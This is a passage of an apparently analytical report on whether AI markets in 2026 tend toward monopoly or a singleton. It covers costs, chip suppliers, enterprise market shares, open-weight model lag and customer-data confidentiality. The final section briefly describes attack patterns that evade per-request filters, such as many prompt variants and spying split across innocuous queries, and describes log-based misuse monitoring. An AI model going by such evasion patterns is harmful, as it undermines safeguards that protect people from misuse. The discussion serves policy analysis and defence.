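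Past research on this question gives reason to be wary of confident forecasts. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, when they revised the paper, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and they described the competition as fierce. One of the newcomers, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

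Korinek and Vipra still argued that as frontier models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market for AI is also growing, and they thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

### Is training cheap compared with demand?

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, answer that a fixed cost excludes rivals only if it is large compared with what customers will pay. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Serving the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT might cost about $5 billion, and they expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. On these numbers, OpenAI would spend about $6 billion to take in more than $13 billion, and a second firm that repeated the training would raise the total cost by only a sixth.

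OpenAI did take in $13.07 billion that year, but its costs were $34 billion, according to audited accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $1 billion in Goldstein and Salib's example covers only the final training run, which produces the model customers use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost of AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly 10% of it on final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier labs lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, since a lab runs its experiments once however many customers it has.

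Anthropic's accounts allow a better test. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use of its models cost at least another $5.9 billion. These fixed costs were about two and a half times the cost of serving customers, whereas in Goldstein and Salib's example training costs only a fifth as much as serving. If a second firm had taken half of Anthropic's customers and matched its research, the combined computing bill would have risen from $8.9 billion to nearly $15 billion. By the formal test, AI in 2026 looked much more like a natural monopoly than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

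Customers were still spending enough to support rival labs. After paying for customers' computing, sales partners and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. A lab that keeps the same share needs revenue of about $18 billion a year to pay for research computing on the scale of Anthropic's in early 2026, before it pays its researchers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter alone. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. At those rates, the two companies' customers were spending about $118 billion a year, which could pay for six labs' research computing on that scale.

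But the programmes are about to get much bigger. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Some of the chips will serve customers rather than train models, the contracts run as late as 2045, and about $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled, as Infobae explains. Annual spending is a fairer comparison. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, nearly six times what the company was spending on computing in early 2026.

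If two-thirds of that still went to research, a rival with the same margins would need revenue of about $100 billion a year to keep up. The $118 billion that could pay for six programmes in early 2026 would then pay for one. This is an extreme form of the effect Korinek and Vipra describe, because the calculation holds revenue constant when it was growing fast. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio with a $103 billion computing bill, it would need about $187 billion in revenue, and PYMNTS mentions a target of $190–200 billion for 2028.

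Goldstein and Salib's first step therefore holds through 2026 only if revenue keeps pace. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, which is very fast but well down from 144% in the second quarter. Each dollar of computing brought in $1.70, down from $2.08. If the whole industry falls short of its targets, some labs will probably have to stop competing at the frontier.

### How much a late start saves

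A competitor willing to arrive later may not need to match the leader's spending. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch researchers that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They compare this to a nineteenth-century railway whose track halves in price every eight months. A few years later, a second company could lay the same line for very little and compete on fares.

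Over two years the cost halves three times, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million. Meanwhile, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. The table combines the two rates.

| Time since the leader's $1 billion run | Cost of matching that model | Cost of a new frontier run |
|---|---|---|
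| 6 months | $595 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1 year | $354 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 years | $125 million | $5.8 billion |

At Goldstein and Salib's halving rate, a follower six months behind saves only about 40%, while one two years behind saves much more. That rate doesn't support their claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap. For the claim to hold, the follower would need some other saving as well.

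One such saving comes from skipping the failed experiments. Epoch AI points out that if final training runs are only a tenth of a lab's research computing, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. If the cost had halved every eight months, it would have fallen only to about $16 million by then.

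Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that the figure for GPT-4 leaves out OpenAI's research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published it. That is a good answer as long as labs' results get out. Korinek and Vipra note that labs shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT but have since become more secretive. A leader that kept both its methods and its best model to itself would leave its followers with only the slower discount.

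Goldstein and Salib's third step is that capability rises slowly with computing power. They say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing. Suppose it takes a thousand times as much. Then a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing reaches 79% of its performance, and one with half reaches 93%. The leader spends far more for a small advantage, which makes a runaway commercial lead less likely.

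However, a small advantage can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its tasks. At 98%, it finishes 13%. A buyer would find that the more accurate agent finishes almost three times as many tasks, although the two differ by only one percentage point at each step.

Both steps also depend on old measurements. The scaling law is from 2020 and the eight-month estimate is from March 2024, when labs improved their models mainly by training them to predict more text. Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that this period is over. The same rates may apply to newer training methods, but Goldstein and Salib give no evidence for this.

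### Will an older model do?

For many jobs, such as summarising meetings, last year's model works well enough that a company has little reason to pay for a new one. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leading developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do, and that these tasks become fewer as other developers catch up.

In 2026 customers paid a lot for that set of tasks. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Throughout that time, good models a few months behind were free to download. If they had been close substitutes, Anthropic should have had to lower its prices towards its costs. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts did take about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but that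 is less than 4% of the third quarter's revenue.

The high margins may also be due to a shortage of computing. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, which leaves it no need to cut prices. Much more capacity is due in 2027. If margins stay high once the shortage eases, that would be stronger evidence that buyers won't settle for an older model.

An older model is an even weaker substitute when the buyer is competing against someone who has the newer one. A six-month-old model can summarise a meeting as well as it did at release, but it may be of little use against a better model that is looking for holes in the buyer's network. AISI's Zero Energy test showed how much better at hacking a newer model can be. Goldstein and Salib's argument is about prices, where an older model only has to be good enough, but a country or company trying to resist a would-be singleton needs a model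 that can compete with the singleton's.

### User data after reinforcement learning

Goldstein and Salib also think that the data feedback loop is weak. They contrast AI with social media, where each new member gives every existing member one more person to reach. ChatGPT's users gain nothing directly when a stranger signs up. They may gain indirectly if the stranger's conversations improve the model, but each extra batch improves it less than the last. Too much of this data can even do harm. In 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a model that flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to overtraining on what users liked.

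Their main argument is based on a change in how labs train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer the developer can check, such as a maths problem. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to correct answers. A lab improves its models by inventing good problems and building virtual environments where the models can practise them. Goldstein and Salib say user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant" for this.

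The economics of data had already cast some doubt on the loop. According to Korinek and Vipra, the economist Joshua Gans showed that a trailing firm can benefit more from new data than the leader if the value of extra data falls off quickly enough. In his blog post *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans compares training data to textbooks and the feedback loop to a study group, which lets a student from a poor school catch up with richer classmates. The loop can therefore help an entrant as well as an incumbent, if the entrant can attract some users.

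Mathematics is an easy case for reinforcement learning, though, because a computer can check the answer. An environment that checks the quality of a repair plan or a negotiation is much harder to build. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and they concede that user data might become important again for such jobs. Nadella assumes that user data is already important when he warns that companies leak knowledge with every correction. Whether a supplier could collect those corrections depends partly on whether its customers let it.

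Reinforcement learning does not remove the advantage of size either. A lab has to pay for building the environments and for the computing used in millions of attempts before it has sold anything. A firm with twice the customers can spread that cost over twice the sales. If Goldstein and Salib are right about user data, having many users becomes less of an advantage, but having a large research budget becomes more of one.

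### Who controls the chips?

Everything so far concerns firms that sell models. To keep their analysis clear, Goldstein and Salib leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, along with the effects of vertical integration. They agree in their footnotes that those markets are substantially more concentrated than the market for models. This leaves a large gap in their case, because a market with many able developers could still have a single supplier if only one of them could get chips.

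In early 2024, Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to Korinek and Vipra. Goldstein and Salib expected other firms to challenge it, and Anthropic's contracts suggest that this has begun. Of the commitments Anthropic has disclosed by supplier, about $282 billion is for Google's own chips, including those it leases from Broadcom, which helps Google make them. Its deals for Nvidia chips come to about $251 billion. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and AMD's processors, and has written software that moves work between all four kinds, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

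There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. All four companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print them. Neither sells AI models, but a government with influence over either could do more to decide who has frontier AI than any number of competing labs could.

The cloud companies are in a more awkward position because they do sell models. Anthropic said in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors and rivals, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic also said that the three increasingly see it as a competitor and have not been willing to supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

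This could push the market either way. If the cloud companies reserve more and more of their chips for their own models, independent labs will shrink and a few integrated companies will remain. Google is the strongest candidate, with its own chips, data centres, models and consumer products. On the other hand, a lab that looks likely to dominate has to buy its computing from companies that would suffer if it did, and they can limit how much they sell. They also have a reason to keep several labs in business, because a chip owner with only one big customer is in a weak bargaining position. Even SpaceX's AI unit, which grew out of xAI and builds competing models, has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity to Anthropic.

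Google's record shows that integration doesn't guarantee success. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had more money and computers than any start-up. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. But both labs relied on money and data centres from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself, so their success is better evidence that large technology companies will back each other's rivals than that a lab can succeed without such backing.

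Long contracts may make it harder for the next start-up to repeat this. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and a newcomer has to find chips that nobody has reserved. Anthropic also has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand fell, it would do better to cut its prices almost to nothing than to leave the chips idle, and a smaller rival might not survive the price war.

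Suppliers are sharing some of this risk. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay for one group of leased chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Broadcom therefore has a financial interest in Anthropic's survival, though it doesn't own the company. A start-up without such a backer would struggle to borrow as much. But if a large lab failed, its creditors would have hundreds of thousands of chips to rent out, and newcomers could enter the market for much less.

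### From a few sellers to one ruler

The 2026 figures best fit an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Research costs are too high for dozens of firms to stay at the frontier, but revenue has been high enough to support more than one. Customers' differing tastes also help more than one firm survive. Goldstein and Salib mention users who find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and they think many people will keep paying for both.

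They also describe a scenario in which competition works as they expect. By 2045, world output has grown to $672 trillion, and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year but a profit margin of only 1%, because rivals and fast followers keep prices close to cost. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies immensely powerful. A firm with thin margins can run a large part of the economy, and its customers may depend on it constantly.

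Even a true natural monopoly does not necessarily govern anyone. Electricity networks have been local monopolies for over a century without governing the towns they supply. Governments have traditionally responded to natural monopolies by letting one firm dominate and then setting its prices and standards. Goldstein and Salib oppose this for AI because they think nobody, including officials, can predict which research will succeed. But a monopolist that a government could regulate this way is far from being a singleton.

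Korinek and Vipra think AI could be different because, if models could do any intellectual work, controlling the market would bring unprecedented political and social power. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their earlier draft, adds that such firms might shape their own regulation. A dominant lab could also use its models to develop their successors, whereas an electricity company can't use its product to invent a better power station. The lab would have the whole industry's revenue to spend on this, and its former rivals would have no customers to pay for catching up. Even as the cheapest supplier, it would still be subject to governments and depend on TSMC for chips.

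## What has competition between AI suppliers looked like so far?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were receiving most of the money that American businesses spent on AI models. OpenAI had lost its early lead among those customers, and no developer had kept the best public model for long. The leader at any given moment is harder to identify, partly because two of the best-known surveys come from investors in the companies they rank.

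### Who leads the business market?

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimated in its annual enterprise report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), that Anthropic had 40% of US businesses' spending on AI models, up from 12% in 2023. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%, while Google's had risen from 7% to 21%. In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers how much of their AI work ran on each model, and gave more weight to heavier users.

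Two months later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of spending. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in real work rather than tests, and 44% used Anthropic's.

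Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz counted different customers. Menlo measured spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's own software calls a model, and included start-ups that build products on those models. Andreessen Horowitz left out start-ups that make AI coding tools. Those start-ups buy a lot of model access, and Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market, compared with 21% for OpenAI.

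Coding start-ups probably can't explain the whole gap. Menlo estimated that API spending was $12.5 billion in 2025 and spending on AI coding tools was $4 billion. Even if the toolmakers passed all $4 billion on to model suppliers and OpenAI got none of it, 56% of the remaining $8.5 billion would give OpenAI 38% of the total, well above Menlo's 27%. Other start-ups may account for some of the rest, as may companies outside the United States, which Menlo did not survey. Chance could also matter, since a few heavy spenders can swing the result for 100 companies, and so could selection, since Andreessen Horowitz did not choose its executives at random. These factors could have led each firm to find its own investment in the lead without falsifying anything.

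Menlo's next survey showed a more concentrated market. Anthropic's share of API spending had reached 55% and OpenAI's 31%, while Google's had dropped to 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The research firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo in September, according to a Chinese business newspaper (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

Such shares can be summarised as the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market equally concentrated. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the firms' squared shares, so a monopoly scores 1. Menlo's figures for the top three suppliers give about 3.6 in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026, and including the small suppliers would barely change either number.

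The closest thing to a neutral measure comes from Ramp, which handles other companies' cards and bills. Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI supplier, so the result does not depend on which executives agree to answer a survey. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% of these customers to 32.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI in October. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, had 6.3%, up from about 4% a month earlier.

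Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that Ramp's count leaves out large enterprises that use other payment companies. The count also treats a firm that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, so a few technology companies could change which supplier leads in sales without visibly changing the number of customers.

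In August 2026, Marshall's news site, VentureBeat, surveyed companies with at least 100 employees about the platform they mainly use to run AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. OpenAI came first. Microsoft had led in the spring, Anthropic in June, and Microsoft again in July, though Marshall warns that the sample changed each time.

| Source | Date of data | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
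|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | Share of US API spending | 40% | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Large companies using its models in production | 44% | 78% |
| Marshall | August 2026 | Companies whose main agent platform it supplies | 11% | 33% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | Share of US API spending | 55% | 31% |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | US businesses that pay it anything | 44.8% | 40.6% |

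Anthropic probably led in total revenue by the autumn, but its lead was not secure. In the week of 7 September, developers using OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to whichever model they choose, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. An early lead did not protect OpenAI, whose share of the business market fell from half in 2023 to about a quarter two years later.

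### Using several suppliers at once

Most large companies do not rely on one developer. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies in their sample were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Ramp's payment data show a similar pattern among smaller firms. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI of any kind. If 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, then at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both, or about half of the businesses that paid for AI.

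Companies that try open-weight models tend to add them to the models they already use. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looks at businesses that use platforms offering hundreds of models, many of them open-weight. In June, 93.2% of these businesses also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median for businesses that bought AI. Heavy users have the most to gain from matching each job to a suitable model. They also supply most of the revenue, so their spending keeps several developers in business.

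Even so, companies seldom switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous twelve months. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had not changed models.

OpenAI lost half its market share between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, but the market was growing so fast that shares could change without many customers leaving. Menlo's estimate of API spending rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion the following July. A supplier that kept all its existing business but won no new business over that period would have seen its share fall by 58%.

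This helps challengers only while the market grows quickly. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October 2026. If growth stays that slow, challengers will have to take work from models that customers already use, and switching costs will matter more.

Switching to another supplier can take little technical work. Services such as OpenRouter let a developer send the same request to a different company's model. But a business may also have to rewrite instructions it tuned to the old model, check whether the new one makes different mistakes, and repeat its security review. Wang and colleagues say switching costs are rising, and that many OpenAI customers stay with older models because those models work well enough.

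Agents could make it harder to switch suppliers. Marshall describes a control layer that governs which agents run, what each may access and what happens when a step fails. A company that builds this layer with its model supplier's tools may have to rebuild it when it switches to another supplier. Of the 75 companies in the August survey that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69% had made those tools their main platform. Many buyers seem aware of the danger. Only 26% of the 169 respondents expected a model supplier to control their agents by the end of 2026, while 33% expected to combine a supplier's tools with outside ones. Their most common worry about giving a supplier control was having less freedom to mix models and tools.

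An agent may also store context, such as notes on a company's projects and corrections from its staff, which can make switching suppliers harder. If the company keeps those notes as ordinary files, another developer's agent can read them immediately. If the supplier holds them in a proprietary format, or has used them to adjust the model's weights, the company would have to teach the next agent much of that context again. VentureBeat asked who would control the agents, not who would hold their memory, so its survey doesn't show how much harder stored context already makes switching.

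### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Five points is about five months of progress for OpenAI, whose main model gained about eight points in Epoch AI's data between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI cannot have done five months of research in eight days, so it must have had GPT-6.2 well under way when Fable 5.2 appeared. The time between two releases therefore measures how long a company had the best product, but it is a much weaker guide to how far ahead its researchers were.

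Earlier leads were also short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.5 points more than GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 matched it 23 days later. Google passed OpenAI again in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which GPT-5.4 Pro overtook two weeks later. Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released six models that all scored between 155.1 and 156.6. Epoch AI's margin of error is much wider than that 1.5-point spread (its range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166), so it is often unclear which company was ahead.

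How models rank can also depend on how much computing a customer pays for. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Fable 5.2 first on its index at the model's maximum effort setting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the leading models tied one setting lower.

The best model does not always win the most business, either. Google lost more than half its share of API spending in the year after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market in July 2026, yet it made up only 6% of the tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers charge for) that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* attributes this to the model's price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn a technical lead into control of the market, a developer would have to offer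 an advantage that customers thought worth paying for, and keep it for longer than a few weeks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Competition from open-weight models is especially important to the argument against a singleton, because a leader cannot buy them up or switch them off once people have copies. The usual way to measure how close they are is to look up when a closed model first did as well:

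lag = date the open model's weights became public − first date a closed model scored at least as high

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this rule to the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December, so the lag had grown by those 29 days to 93. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95 days.

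The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which may differ from the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Five days after Moonshot published Kimi's weights, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The release did not change the lag, because the date on which a closed model first reached 337 was still the same.

Small differences in score can also produce large differences in lag. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in early April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 two weeks later, and the first closed model to match that was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6. A difference of less than two points, well within the margin of error, shortened the measured lag by three months.

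Epoch AI's own estimate for early 2026 was an average of four months, up from three in October 2025. This is shorter than either of these estimates, which shows that the result depends heavily on the rule for deciding when two models are level. The browser maker Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used data on the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

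The kind of benchmark makes a bigger difference. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. But private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Raschka's three months comes from an index that may share the weakness of public benchmarks, so it is safer to treat it as the low end of the range.

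Forecasts of how far open models would lag behind closed ones have not been very accurate. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. Instead, they fell further behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The best open model trailed by three points in September. In November, the closed model Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, though Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder in the meantime.

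Few developers publish open-weight models as good as Kimi. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. 岳 reports that Chinese developers received 89% of what American businesses spent on open models in 2026, with 61% going to Kimi alone. If Moonshot, Kimi's developer, lost access to chips or decided to keep its weights private, the lag for everyone who relies on open models could double. Losing access to chips is a real possibility, since the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips in other Asian countries. Reuters reported that the reduced supply had delayed new models from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM. Closed developers have also made it harder for others to copy their models by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could grow to nine months as a result.

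Closed developers might also pull ahead by training directly on live feedback from their users, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the first clear technical area where they could dominate. Developers who publish their weights may never see how people use them. Open models also bring in less money to fund their successors. They handled 19% of American businesses' AI use in 2026 but received only 4% of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

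Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small firm would usually have to rent a large model from someone else, but hosting companies, universities and governments can run one themselves, which is enough to keep a leader from being the only one with the technology.

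### Unreleased models and faster progress

All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leading lab routinely held models back for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, an open model three months behind the public frontier would be seven months behind the private one. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, so the gap between the labs themselves could be smaller, but outsiders can't download those models.

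OpenAI has published perplexity measurements for several models, including its next one, which it had not released. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after the main phase of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that it changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and further in the unreleased model. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

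If progress sped up in this way, past lags would be a poor guide to how safe it is to be behind. The same three-month lag under Raschka's method would mean the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, but 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

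## Do confidentiality demands keep data out of any single system?

Even the most capable model lacks most of what its users know. A bank has records of years of lending decisions, a power company knows which of its lines fail in a storm, and an army has plans that no outsider may see. If one AI could learn from all of them, its owner would be much harder to challenge than the owner of a model trained mainly on public text. But the companies and governments that hold this data worry that it will leak, that they will lose control of it, or that it will help train a future competitor. If enough of them withhold their data, no single system can learn from all of it.

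The worry about competitors grew in 2026. Anthropic launched products for law and design firms, competing with the software companies that already serve them, according to Semafor. In June, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described partners and customers as increasingly fearful of Anthropic's power. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* reports that the company is also moving into drug development. AI labs send engineers to help clients install their models, and those engineers learn how the clients operate.

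Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, answers that Claude Code, its programming tool, did not put its rivals Replit and Cursor out of business. According to Semafor, the real question is whether labs can make more money by helping law firms, architects and drug companies or by doing that work themselves. Customers can't know the answer in advance, so they have reason to be careful with their data now.

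### What a supplier can do with customer data

When a bank asks an AI model to check a contract, the supplier has to process the text for the model to answer. The supplier can also log the exchange by keeping a copy of the question and answer. It can collect metadata, such as how often the bank uses the model, at what times and with which other programs. It can also train on the exchange, adjusting the model's weights so that later versions behave differently for everyone.

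A supplier may honestly say it has deleted every record a customer uploaded and still be running a model trained on those records, as Andy Frawley, who runs the data company Data Axle, points out in TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*. Retraining the model without them is expensive, and most suppliers have no reliable way to remove one customer's influence from a finished model.

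A customer's knowledge enters a shared model only through training, but logs could also help a would-be singleton. A supplier with readable logs from most banks, ministries and weapons makers would know a great deal about their plans, including any plans to resist it. Metadata reveals less, though an outsider who saw a sudden rise in late-night use by a company's merger lawyers could still suspect a deal.

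Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train on business customers' data by default, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, but they do collect metadata. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid both labs from training on its data but let them gather technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications the models connect to, and says neither lab has clearly explained what it collects. Anthropic says its usage data is aggregated and anonymised, and OpenAI says it uses such data only to understand how people use its services.

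The terms for personal accounts are looser. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its personal plans whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for five years, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. OpenAI and Google already trained on personal ChatGPT and Gemini chats unless the user opted out. An employee who pastes a company document into a personal account may therefore give it to the AI provider without the employer knowing. The Information judged, in an article on whether AI providers threaten their customers, that the real danger lies in usage data and in chats that customers share voluntarily.

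Customers have little means of checking what a supplier does with their data, and they cannot tell from a model's weights whether their files shaped it. The Reuters story mentions unattributed claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. Customers who cannot rule this out have a reason to want the logs kept where the supplier can't reach them.

### The dispute over Fable's logs

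Before June 2026, Anthropic deleted API customers' prompts and answers within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Customers with especially sensitive data could negotiate zero data retention. On 9 June, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required everyone who used them to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The change mainly affected customers who had negotiated zero retention, since the standard terms already let Anthropic keep data for up to 30 days.

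Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and each question in a spying campaign may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained logs by default. A small group of reviewers can read them when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they look. Anthropic also said it would not use the logs for training.

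In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the text. Microsoft had already restricted its employees' use of Anthropic's latest model while it reviewed the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps*.

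On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had begun demanding new guarantees or cutting back. The table draws on later accounts of that article in Tom's Hardware, NDTV and Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026).

| Organisation | Reported response |
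|---|---|
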